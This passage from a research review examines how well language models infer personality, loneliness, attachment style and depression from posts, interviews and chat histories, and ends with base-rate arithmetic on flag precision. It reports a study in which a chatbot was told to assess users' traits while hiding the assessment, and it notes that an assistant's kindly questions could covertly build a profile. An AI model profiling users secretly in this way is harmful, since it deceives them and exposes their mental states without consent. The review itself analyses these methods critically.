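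The instructions differed too. Wright and colleagues had models answer personality questions as the person would, whereas the interview scores in the table came from asking for each trait directly. But when Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, asked models to predict people's answers to the ten individual questions, no correlation exceeded .27. The highest was for "tends to be lazy", which they suggest people often reveal outright, for example by admitting that they procrastinate. If so, even the best result depended partly on explicit disclosures. Asking the models to reason before scoring the traits did not consistently help.

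The most plausible remaining explanations are the kind of text and the models themselves. Ringwald and colleagues used large models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, while the OpenAI models in the interview studies were small "mini" versions. There may also be a problem with the interview labels. People usually rate themselves above the midpoint for agreeableness and conscientiousness, but these participants averaged 2.63 and 2.74 on a scale from 1 to 5. The difficult experiences they had been through might have lowered their scores. A scoring error in one of the five original studies could also have lowered them, although nothing in the papers confirms one. The clearest test would be to run Wright and colleagues' procedure on the interviews and also check the questionnaire scoring.

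### Whether better models raise accuracy

If the models are the main limit on accuracy, newer ones should do better on the same text, but the evidence so far is mixed. On the same Facebook posts, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all five traits, but the average rose only from .27 to .31, and none of the individual differences was statistically significant. On the interviews, GPT-5 mini did worse than GPT-4.1 mini on all five traits. These studies did not test the much stronger models released since.

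Better models show more of an advantage in comparisons with older methods. The University of Michigan reports that language models performed much better than older text-analysis methods on the same diaries and streams of thought. But in *Head versus heart*, BERT was only slightly better than LIWC at predicting depression from Facebook posts. Better models may help more when people talk freely about their lives than when they write short public posts.

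The Italian results suggest that much of the limit on accuracy comes from the Facebook posts themselves. The two models' scores for the same year's posts agreed more closely than either model's scores did from one year to the next. Marengo and colleagues conclude that changes in what people wrote affected the scores more than differences between the models did. A better model can't infer a trait that someone's posts didn't reveal that year. But models trained on similar data could miss the same signs of personality, so their agreement doesn't prove that they found everything in the text.

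Training a model on people's questionnaire scores can also show whether text contains information that zero-shot scoring misses. Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini on about four-fifths of the interviews and tested it on the rest, about 104 people. In the better of two training runs, the correlation was .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness. Neuroticism was about .41 in both runs, extraversion was .39 in one run and .17 in the other, and openness was slightly negative in both.

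The figure of .72 is suspiciously high. It is well above the agreement that Connelly and Ones found between family members' ratings and self-ratings, and correcting for the short questionnaire raises it to about .86. If these results are right, the interviews contain a great deal of information about personality that the untrained model fails to use.

The model may have learned to recognise which of the five studies a person came from. This would be easy, since firefighters talked about fires and students about classes. If the groups also differed in average conscientiousness, the model could predict scores fairly well without distinguishing one firefighter from another. The published correlations pool all the groups, so they can't rule this out. A simpler model trained on 82 people reached .58 for conscientiousness and did no better with 414, as you would expect if it had learned a crude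 difference between groups.

An earlier analysis of the same interviews gives another reason for caution. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used one of the same embedding models and the same kind of regression, but found a correlation of only .07 for conscientiousness, compared with .48 in the later paper. With about 100 people in each test, a different random choice of test participants would rarely produce so large a gap. Testing the trained models separately within each group would show how much they had learned about individuals.

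Even a model that was much better at inferring personality from text might not agree much more closely with self-reports. For 68 of the Facebook users, Peters and Matz also had personality ratings from friends. For conscientiousness, the models' ratings matched the friends' ratings more closely than either matched the users' own. The sample is small, but the models may be detecting the impression a person makes on others, which differs from that person's questionnaire answers.

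## Loneliness and attachment style

Loneliness is the feeling of having fewer or less satisfying relationships than one would like. Social isolation is a measurable lack of contact with other people. The two are only moderately correlated, because people can feel lonely in company and content on their own (Veiga de Araújo, Pereira and Soares, 2026, *From verbal fluency to naturalistic speech*). The writer of the cover-letter message says that their flatmate is away and that they have nobody else to ask. They are alone for the night, but they may be lonely or may be enjoying having the flat to themselves. *SOLO* (2020), a collection of tweets about being alone, treats chosen time alone as solitude and compares the language people use for it with the language they use for loneliness.

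Researchers who predict loneliness from text have labelled people as lonely in different ways. Some use a questionnaire such as the UCLA Loneliness Scale, some ask readers to judge what people wrote, and some search for the word "lonely".

### Social media posts

Guntuku, Schneider and colleagues (2019), in *Studying expressions of loneliness in individuals using twitter*, took the last approach. They selected 6,202 users who had written "lonely" or "alone" at least five times in tweets posted in Pennsylvania between 2012 and 2016. They matched each one with a user of similar age and the same gender who had written neither word. They then deleted every tweet containing either word and trained a model to predict from the remaining tweets which group each user belonged to, with an AUC of .86.

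That is well above the .69 to .72 for detecting depression from Facebook posts, but nobody in the Twitter study completed a loneliness questionnaire. The model learned to recognise people who often write "lonely" or "alone", and a tweet saying "leave me alone" would count. When two of the researchers read 100 of the tweets, they judged that 76% expressed loneliness. A very lonely person who never tweeted about it could have ended up in the control group. People who used the two words also posted nearly twice as much as the controls, which gave them more chances to use those words. However, Guntuku and colleagues report that their results held when they also matched people on posting frequency.

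Labels from readers have a similar weakness. *Many Ways to Be Lonely* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on Reddit posts that annotators had labelled as lonely or not, and the model classified more than 97% correctly. Some of the posts came from forums about loneliness, where people tend to say outright that they are lonely, so the result mainly measures how well the model recognises disclosures. *Analyzing Trends of Loneliness Through Large-Scale Analysis of Social Media Postings* (Mazuz and Yom-Tov, 2020) asked crowd workers to fill in a short UCLA loneliness scale as if they had written a given post. The scores are therefore readers' guesses. If readers overlook loneliness that a writer hides, a model trained on their answers will learn to overlook it too.

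Recent work with large language models has mostly kept this design. In *Why Are We Lonely?*, Kim, Paek and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 rate Reddit posts by people caring for a sick relative and by other users. Three nursing professors rewrote the UCLA items to describe "the author" and dropped five of the 20 because an outside reader would struggle to judge them. For each remaining item, GPT-5 answered "yes", "no" or "not judgeable" and had to cite explicit evidence from the post.

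GPT-5 gave the same answer as a student annotator 76% of the time on 29 caregivers' posts and 80% on 31 others. It agreed least often when the annotator answered "no", matching 63% of those answers for caregivers and 47% for the others. These results give little idea of how well GPT-5 can infer hidden loneliness, because the instructions required explicit evidence and the researchers chose posts that already scored high. The people who wrote the posts never rated their own loneliness.

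*Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness* (2025) describes a test with a better label, in which a language model used records of university students' phone use to fill in an eight-item UCLA loneliness scale on their behalf. Because the model worked from phone records, the test doesn't show what a model can infer from the students' writing.

### Interviews with older adults

Badal, Graham and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Natural Language Processing*, compared whether people said they were lonely with how they scored on a questionnaire. They interviewed 80 residents, with an average age of 83, at a retirement community in San Diego County. The first question was "Do you ever feel lonely, and if so, how often?" The researchers labelled each person as lonely or not, first by whether they said yes and then by whether they scored above 40 on the UCLA loneliness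 scale, which runs from 20 to 80.

The two labels often differed. Of the 30 people who scored above 40, 11 (seven of the 13 men and four of the 17 women) had not said they felt lonely. The numbers are small, but they fit the earlier finding that men report less loneliness when a question uses the word. An assistant that relied on users to mention loneliness would probably miss a larger share of lonely men than of lonely women.

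The best model predicted who would say yes with an AUC of .96 and who would score above 40 on the UCLA scale with an AUC of .79. For both labels, the most informative feature came from the interviewer. The interviewer asked people who denied feeling lonely a follow-up question about why others might feel lonely, so the presence of that question revealed their answer, much as Ellie's questions did in the depression interviews. The researchers also tested each model on only about 16 people and reported the best of ten runs. For the UCLA label, the published figures are consistent with a model that correctly identified four of seven lonely people and wrongly flagged one of nine others.

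*Do Words Matter?* (Badal, Nebeker and colleagues, 2021), a second study of the same community, relied mainly on a part of the interview about relationships that did not specifically mention loneliness. The AUC was .75 for the 84 people with UCLA scores. The model correctly identified 24 of the 35 lonely people and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 49. Lonelier women used "we", "us" and "our" less often (correlation of −.31). This is better evidence of latent inference, although the model also used people's level of education. The AUC is probably somewhat too high because the researchers kept the set of features that scored best.

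The largest of these interview studies had weaker results. *Predictors of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Multimodal Analysis* (Khandode, Kosuri and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,465 phone calls with 310 older adults. Staff from the residents' housing communities asked an open question on a topic such as hobbies or memories, then read out three statements about satisfaction with relationships. The model's predictions from the words correlated .28 with the residents' answers to these statements, and adding the sound of the voice raised this only to .30. Friends' ratings correlate somewhat more strongly, at .37.

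Even .28 may be slightly too high. The recordings included the questionnaire, so the researchers deleted "agree", "disagree" and similar words from the transcripts. But if someone explained why they disagreed that their relationships were satisfying, the explanation could have stayed in.

Khandode and colleagues also compared Black and White participants. Among White participants, self-reference, uncertainty and negative emotion were all associated with greater loneliness. No LIWC category was reliably associated with greater loneliness among Black participants. Rai and colleagues found a similar pattern for several markers of depression on Facebook.

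*Automatic Assessment of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Speech Analysis* reports the highest correlation with a questionnaire, .76, for a model that used both voice and wording. However, the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the sample was only 57 people in Japan and the study with more than five times as many people found .30.

There is little other evidence from older adults. Veiga de Araújo and colleagues found 34 studies of language and loneliness or isolation, but most used tests such as naming as many animals as possible. Only five analysed speech by computer, each with 57 to 97 people. Those five include the two San Diego studies and *Decoding loneliness* (Wang, Goel and colleagues, 2024). *Decoding loneliness* shares several authors with the San Diego studies and has the same number of participants as the second, so the three samples are probably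 not independent.

### Telling loneliness from depression

Loneliness and depression also overlapped in *Head versus heart*, where 2,986 American Facebook users completed the PHQ-9 and a three-question UCLA scale. The two scores correlated at .55, so a user's PHQ-9 score alone predicted their loneliness about twice as well as the words did in the 310-person interview study.

In the Facebook posts, 27 of the 31 LIWC categories that correlated with loneliness also correlated with depression. The researchers then held depression constant, in effect comparing people who were equally depressed but differed in loneliness. The table shows some of the categories, with age and gender held constant throughout.

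| Type of word | Correlation with loneliness | With depression held constant |
|---|---|---|
| "We", "us", "our" | −.12 | −.07 |
| Affiliation ("love", "friends") | −.11 | −.08 |
| Family | −.08 | −.06 |
| Differentiation ("but", "not", "if") | .11 | .06 |
| "I", "me", "my" | .10 | Not reliable |
| Anxiety | .10 | Not reliable |
| Sadness | .09 | Not reliable |

The words about sadness and themselves that most people would expect from lonely writers seem to reflect the depression that often accompanies loneliness. At the same level of depression, the main remaining sign is that lonelier people use "we" and mention their families slightly less. This makes sense and fits the result for women in San Diego, but a correlation of .07 is close to useless for judging one person. Missing mentions are also hard to interpret in conversations with an assistant, because few people have a reason to mention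 their family while asking for help with a spreadsheet.

The Twitter model probably relied heavily on general distress. Guntuku and colleagues ran the tweets through existing models that estimate depression, anxiety and anger from language. People who wrote "lonely" or "alone" scored higher on all three (d = 0.81 for depression, 0.75 for anxiety and 0.95 for anger). A d of 0.95 corresponds to an AUC of .75, so a model built to measure anger could have separated the two groups moderately well. The researchers warn that their findings may not be specific to loneliness.

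The San Diego studies have an advantage here. Only about 7% of the residents in the second study had a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, so serious depression can't explain much of that model's success. Mild symptoms might, because the researchers did not control for depression.

Voice has not clearly separated the two conditions either. *Automatic speech analysis can predict loneliness* (Immel, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 96 healthy German speakers sounded, ignoring what they said. When participants described a picture, their voices explained 6% of the variation in UCLA loneliness scores among women and 16% among men. Questionnaires about depression and social anxiety explained more, 16% among women and 28% among men. Adding voice to the questionnaires raised the figure to 21% for women but lowered it to 16% for men. When participants told happy or unhappy stories from their own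 lives, their voices did not reliably predict loneliness.

### Two ways to measure attachment

Attachment style poses a more basic problem, because its two main measures agree poorly. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) describes the four styles defined by levels of anxiety and avoidance. People low on both are secure, those high only on anxiety are preoccupied, those high only on avoidance are dismissing, and those high on both are fearful.

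The questionnaires mostly ask about romantic partners, while the Adult Attachment Interview asks about childhood, including relationships with parents, bereavement and abuse. The interview takes about an hour, and the interviewer asks for specific memories to support any general description. Trained coders then read a word-for-word transcript and base their classification mainly on how coherently the person tells the story, as *A Lifespan Development Theory of Insecure Attachment and Internalizing Symptoms* explains.

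Suppose someone says their mother was wonderful. If they describe her comforting them after a fall, and can also talk calmly about the times she lost her temper, coders will tend to classify them as secure. If they can't recall a single example, or insist they remember nothing of their childhood, they sound more like the dismissing speakers that *The Body Speaks* describes. An account still full of anger at her would suggest the preoccupied category. Someone who had a terrible childhood can be classified as secure if they describe it openly and consistently.

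The person who praises their mother but remembers nothing might be rated dismissing in the interview and secure on a questionnaire. The questionnaire relies on self-report, and they may sincerely believe that they are comfortable with closeness. The interview is scored partly on signs that people don't know they are giving. The two measures also cover different relationships, and people who talk defensively about their parents won't necessarily be distant with a partner.

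How accurate a model appears at inferring attachment style depends on whether it is scored against interviews or questionnaires. If the two correlated at .10, a model that reproduced the interview coding perfectly would correlate only .10 with the questionnaire scores, and someone using those scores could call it nearly worthless. It is not obvious which measure matters more for an assistant.

Coders score the Adult Attachment Interview from a transcript, which a language model could also read. But the coding depends on questions that an assistant rarely has reason to ask. People can also edit a typed message before sending it, which could remove the contradictions and lapses that coders look for.

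Even trained coders don't always agree. Researchers report agreement as kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In *Securely stressed*, two certified coders reached .61 on 15 interviews, while *Attachment Representation Moderates the Influence of Emotional Context on Information Processing* reports .84 on 10. With so few interviews, the difference could be chance. A model trained on one coder's work may also learn that coder's mistakes.

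### Classifying attachment from transcripts

Attempts to automate this coding are recent and small. *Chatting Up Attachment* (2024) describes models trained on interviews in which language models played people with different attachment styles. Each training set had 60 simulated interviews, 20 for each of three styles. The models were tested on transcripts from a study of young adults in London, but health professionals had classified only nine of the transcripts.

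Nine interviews are too few to show much about a model's accuracy. Four of the nine people were avoidant, so a model that labeled everyone avoidant would score 44%, and each additional correct answer would add 11 percentage points. Even a perfect score would be consistent with a long-run accuracy as low as 66%.

The method also discards some of the information human coders use, because it turns each answer into an embedding and then averages the embeddings into one list of numbers. That average can capture what someone talked about and some of their tone, but it is much less suited to showing that they called their mother "wonderful" in one answer and then gave no memories that support the description.

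Artificial interviews raise another problem, because a model playing a dismissing person will imitate how it has learned such people sound. *Machine Love* (2023) reports that a language model told to answer an attachment questionnaire as someone with a particular style gave answers typical of that style. Models can evidently reproduce the textbook descriptions. Recognising a real person who fits the description only loosely is harder, and training on caricatures may not help.

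Bredgaard, Trinhammer and Bassignana (2025), in *The Language of Attachment*, used real therapy transcripts in what they call the first exploratory analysis of its kind. Their labels came from a third measure, the Patient Attachment Coding System, which trained coders apply to what patients say in therapy. They point out that confusing preoccupied patients with avoidant ones would probably harm therapy more than other errors would. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which errors a model makes.

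*State of Mind Assessment in Relation to Adult Attachment* also applied text analysis to attachment interviews with anorexia patients. These patients' word patterns could reflect their illness as much as their attachment.

There is less evidence on loneliness than on depression, for which Fisher and colleagues reviewed 123 publications, but it includes questionnaire scores from nearly 3,000 Facebook users. Personality researchers have compared language models' ratings with questionnaires from more than 1,000 people at a time. None of these attempts to infer attachment style compared a model's reading of someone's ordinary writing with that person's own questionnaire. An assistant that described the cover-letter writer as anxiously attached because they asked for help late at night would be guessing, and nobody has measured how often such guesses are right.

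## What conversations with a chatbot reveal

People usually open ChatGPT to get something done, whereas people who keep a research diary or sit for an interview have been asked to describe their lives. A request for a lentil recipe or help with a spreadsheet formula may mention no feelings and no other people. Some of the text may not be the user's own, because people paste in error messages, job adverts and emails from colleagues. A detector that treats a pasted email as the user's writing could measure the colleague's mood instead of the user's.

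Still, personal details build up over a long history. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analysed 1.24 million messages from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who had donated their complete ChatGPT histories. A language model classified 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information. Of those, 25% concerned work or education and 19% concerned lifestyle and habits. Another 12% touched on mental state, personality or mood, or about one in 25 of all messages. Only 1.4% concerned mental health, or about one in 200 of all messages. The personal information in these logs was therefore much more often about people's daily activities than about their feelings.

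Most of the psychological information in a user's chat history probably comes from the few personal conversations. In the ChatGPT histories that Sehgal and colleagues studied, 3.5% of conversations were about mental health. When people discussed health or mental health, those with PHQ-8 scores of 10 or more disclosed more about themselves than those with lower scores (2.14 against 1.90 on a scale from 1 to 5). In a random sample of conversations on other subjects, the two groups' disclosure did not differ reliably. The higher-scoring group sought emotional support more often in that sample, though both groups did so rarely (1.6% against 0.6%).

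### When the chatbot asks the questions

A chatbot doesn't have to wait for personal information to come up. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, tested how much a chatbot gains by asking. They had 566 American adults chat with GPT-4, each sending 15 messages, and randomly assigned each person to one of three bots. The bots differed only in their hidden instructions:

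- The plain assistant's instructions were "You are a helpful assistant."
- The acquaintance bot had to hold a natural conversation, get to know the user and get a sense of their character.
- The assessment bot had to hold a natural conversation while rating the user's Big Five traits, and "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them".

The researchers asked some participants to talk as they would with a person they had just met, and others to use the bot as they would normally use ChatGPT. They did not tell participants the purpose of the study. Afterwards, GPT-4 read each transcript and scored the five traits from 1 to 5, and participants completed a 60-item personality questionnaire. The table shows the correlations between the two sets of scores, averaged over both kinds of user instructions.

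| Trait | Plain assistant | Acquaintance bot | Assessment bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .11 | .24 | .41 |
| Conscientiousness | .03 | .15 | .35 |
| Extraversion | .09 | .19 | .54 |
| Agreeableness | .20 | .27 | .36 |
| Neuroticism | .16 | .24 | .55 |
| Average | .117 | .218 | .443 |

The same model scored every transcript with the same prompt, so the differences must come from the conversations. Changing the bot's instructions nearly quadrupled the average correlation, from .117 to .443. By comparison, using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 to read Facebook posts raised the average by only .04, so the questions a chatbot asks seem to matter much more than how well the model interprets text.

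At a correlation of .117, a model can identify which of two users is in the more extraverted half of the group about 55% of the time, compared with about 70% at .443. The plain assistant's accuracy falls within the range that Connelly and Ones found for strangers, and the assessment bot's falls within their range for family members.

The acquaintance bot also asked personal questions, but inferences from its conversations were half as accurate. Small talk about jobs and hobbies may never cover the subjects that distinguish anxious people from calm ones, whereas a bot assessing neuroticism can ask how someone copes with setbacks.

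Users' intentions made little difference. The assessment bot's average correlation was .448 for people who could use it however they liked and .438 for people told to make conversation. But both groups had a reason to cooperate, because the researchers warned that they could not use responses from anyone who did not engage meaningfully. Outside the study, someone who only wants a recipe can ignore a question about how they handle criticism.

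Peters and colleagues suggest that real users might reveal more because they have genuine needs. They describe their results as a lower bound because the conversations were short and the scoring prompt was simple. That seems fair with respect to the scoring prompt, but accuracy could be lower with real users who are unwilling to answer questions.

The plain assistant is the closest of the three to everyday use, but its results are the least certain. Each combination of bot and user instructions had only about 94 people. Nine of the plain assistant's ten correlations were positive, but only one had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Ordinary requests probably contain some information about personality, but this study can't show which traits they reveal.

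Covert assessment did not make the conversation noticeably less pleasant. Participants' average pleasantness rating, out of 7, was 5.8 for the assessment bot, 6.0 for the acquaintance bot and 5.6 for the plain assistant. Peters and colleagues found no systematic difference in user experience between the assessment and acquaintance bots. However, the acquaintance bot had the higher average in 10 of 12 comparisons, so the assessment may have made the experience slightly worse. The researchers did not ask participants whether they suspected the bot was evaluating them.

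GPT-4's scores were also much too low, an error that a correlation doesn't show. Across all the bots, its neuroticism scores averaged about 1.5 points below people's own on the five-point scale. Someone who rated themselves 3, the midpoint, might therefore look almost free of worry. A company could use such scores to rank its users, but it would be wrong to treat the scores themselves as accurate.

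### Asking as a way to obtain disclosures

Much of the assessment bot's advantage probably comes from people telling it about themselves. If the bot asks someone whether they enjoy parties and they say they dread them, it can give them a low extraversion score with very little inference.

*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* describes a more structured version of this approach. Gemini 2.5 Flash held 20 short conversations with each of 33 people, starting from prepared questions. One question, much like an item on a personality questionnaire, was whether they would rather spend time alone or call a friend after a long and exhausting day.

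The resulting scores correlated with a standard questionnaire at between .38 (agreeableness) and .58 (extraversion). The average was .46, close to the assessment bot's .443, even though these participants knew the purpose of the study. With only 33 people, however, a correlation of .46 is compatible with a true value from about .14 to .69.

An assistant helping with the cover letter could do something similar by fixing the second paragraph and then asking, "Do you usually get this worried about applications?" The answer would probably reveal more about the writer's neuroticism than the original message did. The question would also look like ordinary kindness, and the writer couldn't tell whether the assistant was using the answer to build a personality profile.

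### Personality in real ChatGPT logs

Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, studied logs of ordinary use, which no researcher had influenced. They collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users, an average of 93 each, and trained a model to sort the users into three classes for each personality trait.

The model did better than chance for several combinations of trait and topic. For extraversion, its accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline on chats about relationships and personal reflection. This gain is relative, so it sounds larger than it is. If the baseline was random guessing among three equally common classes, its accuracy would be 33%, and a 44% improvement would raise that to 48%.

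Desmarais reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the highest accuracy for any trait was 61%. If that trait was extraversion, its baseline must have been about 42%, perhaps because one class was larger than the others. In either case, the model chose the wrong class between 39% and 52% of the time.

Chats about relationships plausibly reveal extraversion because they describe how someone behaves around other people. But the 44% is probably somewhat too high if the researchers chose it as one of the best results from many combinations.

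News reports differ on which traits the model inferred best. Desmarais names agreeableness and emotional stability, while RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism. Both lists include neuroticism, since emotional stability is its opposite pole. The other trait may differ because one report used absolute accuracy, which is high whenever most people fall into the same class, and the other used improvement over the baseline.

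Both reports also describe better results with longer histories. That fits the idea that personal details accumulate, but Cögendez and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019 that can process only about 400 words at a time. Although such a model can learn which phrases extraverts tend to use, it can't process months of conversations together and compare what someone wrote about the same friend in March and in June.

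In *ChatGPT 4 and personality prediction*, Eslami, Cheetham and Valizadeh asked a larger model, GPT-4, to infer the personalities of only 36 people from what they had typed into ChatGPT over about 12 weeks. Its inferences correlated with self-reports at .40 for neuroticism. Correlations for the other four traits ranged from .03 for extraversion to .20 for openness, and none of these was reliably above zero.

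The average correlation was about .19, compared with .117 for the plain assistant that Peters and colleagues tested. Twelve weeks of text may be more informative than 15 messages, but with only 36 people the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 also gave too many people scores near the middle of the scale, overestimating low traits and underestimating high ones.

### Depressive symptoms in ChatGPT histories

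The median number of conversations among the 766 people in Sehgal and colleagues' study was about 105. The table compares the 195 people who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8 with the 571 who scored lower.

| Measure | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-talk, per 1,000 words | 25.3 | 30.8 | 0.29 |
| Absolutist words, per 1,000 words | 3.7 | 4.3 | 0.22 |
| Conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% | 0.36 |
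| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% | 0.36 |
| Conversations with sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.45 |
| Conversations seeking emotional support | 5.3% | 11.3% | 0.46 |

The I-talk result is close to the d of 0.26 that Edwards and Holtzman's meta-analysis would predict. This is slightly surprising, because the link between I-talk and depression usually disappears in impersonal tasks, and much of what people ask ChatGPT is impersonal. The absolutist-word result is less than half the gap between individual members of depression forums and those of control forums.

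Users' requests were more informative than either kind of word count. In a sample weighted towards health and mental health, higher-scoring users were about twice as likely to seek emotional support in a given conversation. But asking for support often involves disclosure, since people tend to explain what is wrong. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to label these conversations and did not validate its labels.

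A company can detect late-night use from timestamps, without reading the conversations. The cover-letter writer, awake past 2 a.m. for the third night, would match the pattern, but so would shift workers and new parents. Sehgal and colleagues caution that they can't tell why people used ChatGPT at night.

In the users' own messages, I-talk was only the tenth most informative LIWC category. The most informative category was "he" and "she" words, and the most informative single word was "her". Both had a correlation of .19 with symptoms, while work-related words had a correlation of −.11. People with more symptoms seem to have written more about others and less about their jobs. Gender may explain part of the pattern, because women made up 58% of the higher-scoring group and 43% of the lower-scoring one.

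ChatGPT's replies also contained clues about the users. The word "things" in the replies correlated at .23 with users being in the higher-scoring group, more strongly than any single word the users wrote, probably because replies follow the subject and tone of the user's messages. Deleting a user's messages from a log would therefore not remove all the evidence about them.

The PHQ-8 covers the previous two weeks, so the researchers repeated their comparisons using only conversations from the 90, 60, 30 or 14 days before the survey. If old conversations were the main problem, the differences between groups should have grown as the period got shorter. For I-talk, d rose to 0.37 over 90 days but fell to 0.15 over 14 days, when it was no longer reliable. The median participant had only seven conversations in those 14 days, so noise may have hidden any benefit from the closer match.

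The classifier that reached an AUC of .591 was a logistic regression that used only LIWC categories from users' messages, and it probably missed information in the text. The support-seeking gap alone would correspond to an AUC of about .63 if both groups' scores followed a bell curve. They almost certainly don't, because most people rarely seek support from ChatGPT, so .63 is only a rough guide. Still, a classifier based on what people asked for might have done better.

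It is not clear that ChatGPT referred higher-scoring users to professionals more often than other users. In conversations about health or mental health, it recommended professional help in 16.9% of replies to higher-scoring users and 16.0% of replies to others. Adjusting for topic, age, gender and several other factors gave a difference of 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −0.3 to 5.4, so a small increase is still possible. The result can't show whether ChatGPT could have identified these users, because nobody asked it to.

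### The missing test of stronger models

Neither of the two large log studies shows what a frontier model (one of the most capable available) could infer from a complete history. RoBERTa-base reads short passages, and a logistic regression on word categories can't distinguish someone who is depressed from someone writing an essay about depression. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini labelled conversations one at a time, using only excerpts of up to 2,400 characters.

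A direct test would have a frontier model estimate each person's questionnaire scores from their full chat history, then compare the estimates with their actual scores. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have done this for depression or personality in a large group of ordinary users. The two closest studies each fall short in a different way.

In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) used a modern model, but studied conversations with a mental health chatbot, Ash, rather than ordinary conversations. They analysed 3,953 people who had completed the PHQ-9 before talking to Ash. They trained Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available language model, to estimate each person's score from their first week of conversations. On 422 new users, its estimates correlated .67 with the real scores, and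 the AUC for a score of 10 or more was .88.

That is far above .591, but a better model is only one possible reason. People talk to Ash about their mood and sleep to get help, and 82% of this sample scored 10 or more. The conversations also began soon after the questionnaire. Tieleman and colleagues compared only versions of the same Qwen model, so we don't know how well simple word counts would have done on these conversations.

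Users talked openly about their symptoms, so the model could often rely on what they disclosed. This openness also made it possible to check the questionnaires. The researchers had another language model search 750 transcripts for passages that contradicted people's answers, as when a user reported no sleep problems and then described some to Ash. It found contradictions in 10% of the transcripts.

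Even with all this material, the model wrongly flagged 36% of the people who scored below 10, and it placed only 51 of the 127 people with severe symptoms in the severe range. All the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The company has not released the conversations, so outsiders can't check the results.

Zaman and Garimella did use everyday ChatGPT histories, but they tested demographic inferences instead of psychological ones. They removed messages in which Llama 3.3 70B had found explicit statements about the user, then asked the same model to infer 1,057 users' country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. The table compares its F1 scores, weighted by group size, with those of a simpler model that used a fixed set of features.

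| Target | Simpler model | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Country | .52 | .86 |
| Gender | .64 | .76 |
| Age bracket | .48 | .51 |

The larger model was much better at inferring country but barely better at inferring age. Country can be easy to infer, since someone who writes in Portuguese is probably Brazilian in this sample. Mood and personality have no marker that clear, so inferring them may be more like inferring age.

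Llama also relied on stereotypes. It tended to treat technical questions as a sign that the user was a young man, and it classified 165 of the 360 women as men. It did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. A model inferring personality could make similar mistakes, for example by treating a blunt request for code as a sign of low agreeableness.

Access to a full history seems to matter more for some inferences than others. When Llama settled on the correct answer, it typically needed only the first 5% of the user's messages for gender or country, but 70% for age. A model that reads only a few conversations could therefore miss information that appears gradually.

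A frontier model would probably do better than .591 on the histories that Sehgal and colleagues collected, because it could recognise disclosures and follow a problem from one conversation to the next. It is much less clear that it would approach .88, because no model can detect what a user never typed, and GPT-4.1 mini's personality scores on interviews improved little beyond the first 1,000 words.

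The most useful test would run the same model on complete histories and on the same histories without the messages in which people describe their own mental health. The first result would show how much a company could learn from its logs, and the difference between the two would show how much of that depends on what users disclose. Researchers should also report how well age and gender alone predict the scores, since a model can infer both from ordinary requests.

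## From a group correlation to a judgement about one person

Suppose the classifier built from ChatGPT histories flags the cover-letter writer as depressed. How far that should change anyone's view of the writer depends on the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate (the share of people without the condition whom the classifier flags anyway). Bayes' rule combines the three:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

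The numerator is the share of all users who are flagged correctly, and the denominator is the share who are flagged, correctly or not.

Of the 766 people that Sehgal and colleagues studied, 195 (25%) scored above the PHQ-8 threshold. The classifier found about 95 of them and wrongly flagged about 184 of the other 571, a false-positive rate of 32%. A flagged person therefore has a 34% chance of being above the threshold, compared with 25% for the whole group and 21% for someone who isn't flagged. The researchers call this insufficient for screening or triage.

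If only 10% of users were above the threshold and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would flag 49 of every 1,000 users correctly and 290 wrongly, so its precision would fall to about 14%. A flag would then raise the cover-letter writer's chance of being depressed from 10% to about 14%.

Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1955, when Meehl and Rosen argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. The ChatGPT classifier fails that standard. It sorted 63% of the 766 people correctly. Assuming that nobody was above the threshold would have been right for 75%, but it would have found nobody who needs help.

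### Rare conditions

High precision is even harder to achieve for a suicidal crisis, which is rarer than depression. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. A detector that found 90% of these users and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would be far better than the depression classifier. Among a million users, it would find 1,350 of the 1,500 in crisis but also flag 9,985 others, so its precision would be about 12%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.14%.

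The 0.15% figure includes only people who typed something explicit. Nobody knows the base rate for users who hide a crisis, so we can't calculate the precision of a detector meant to find them.

A shortcut makes it easier to compare detectors across populations. Dividing recall by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, and

odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

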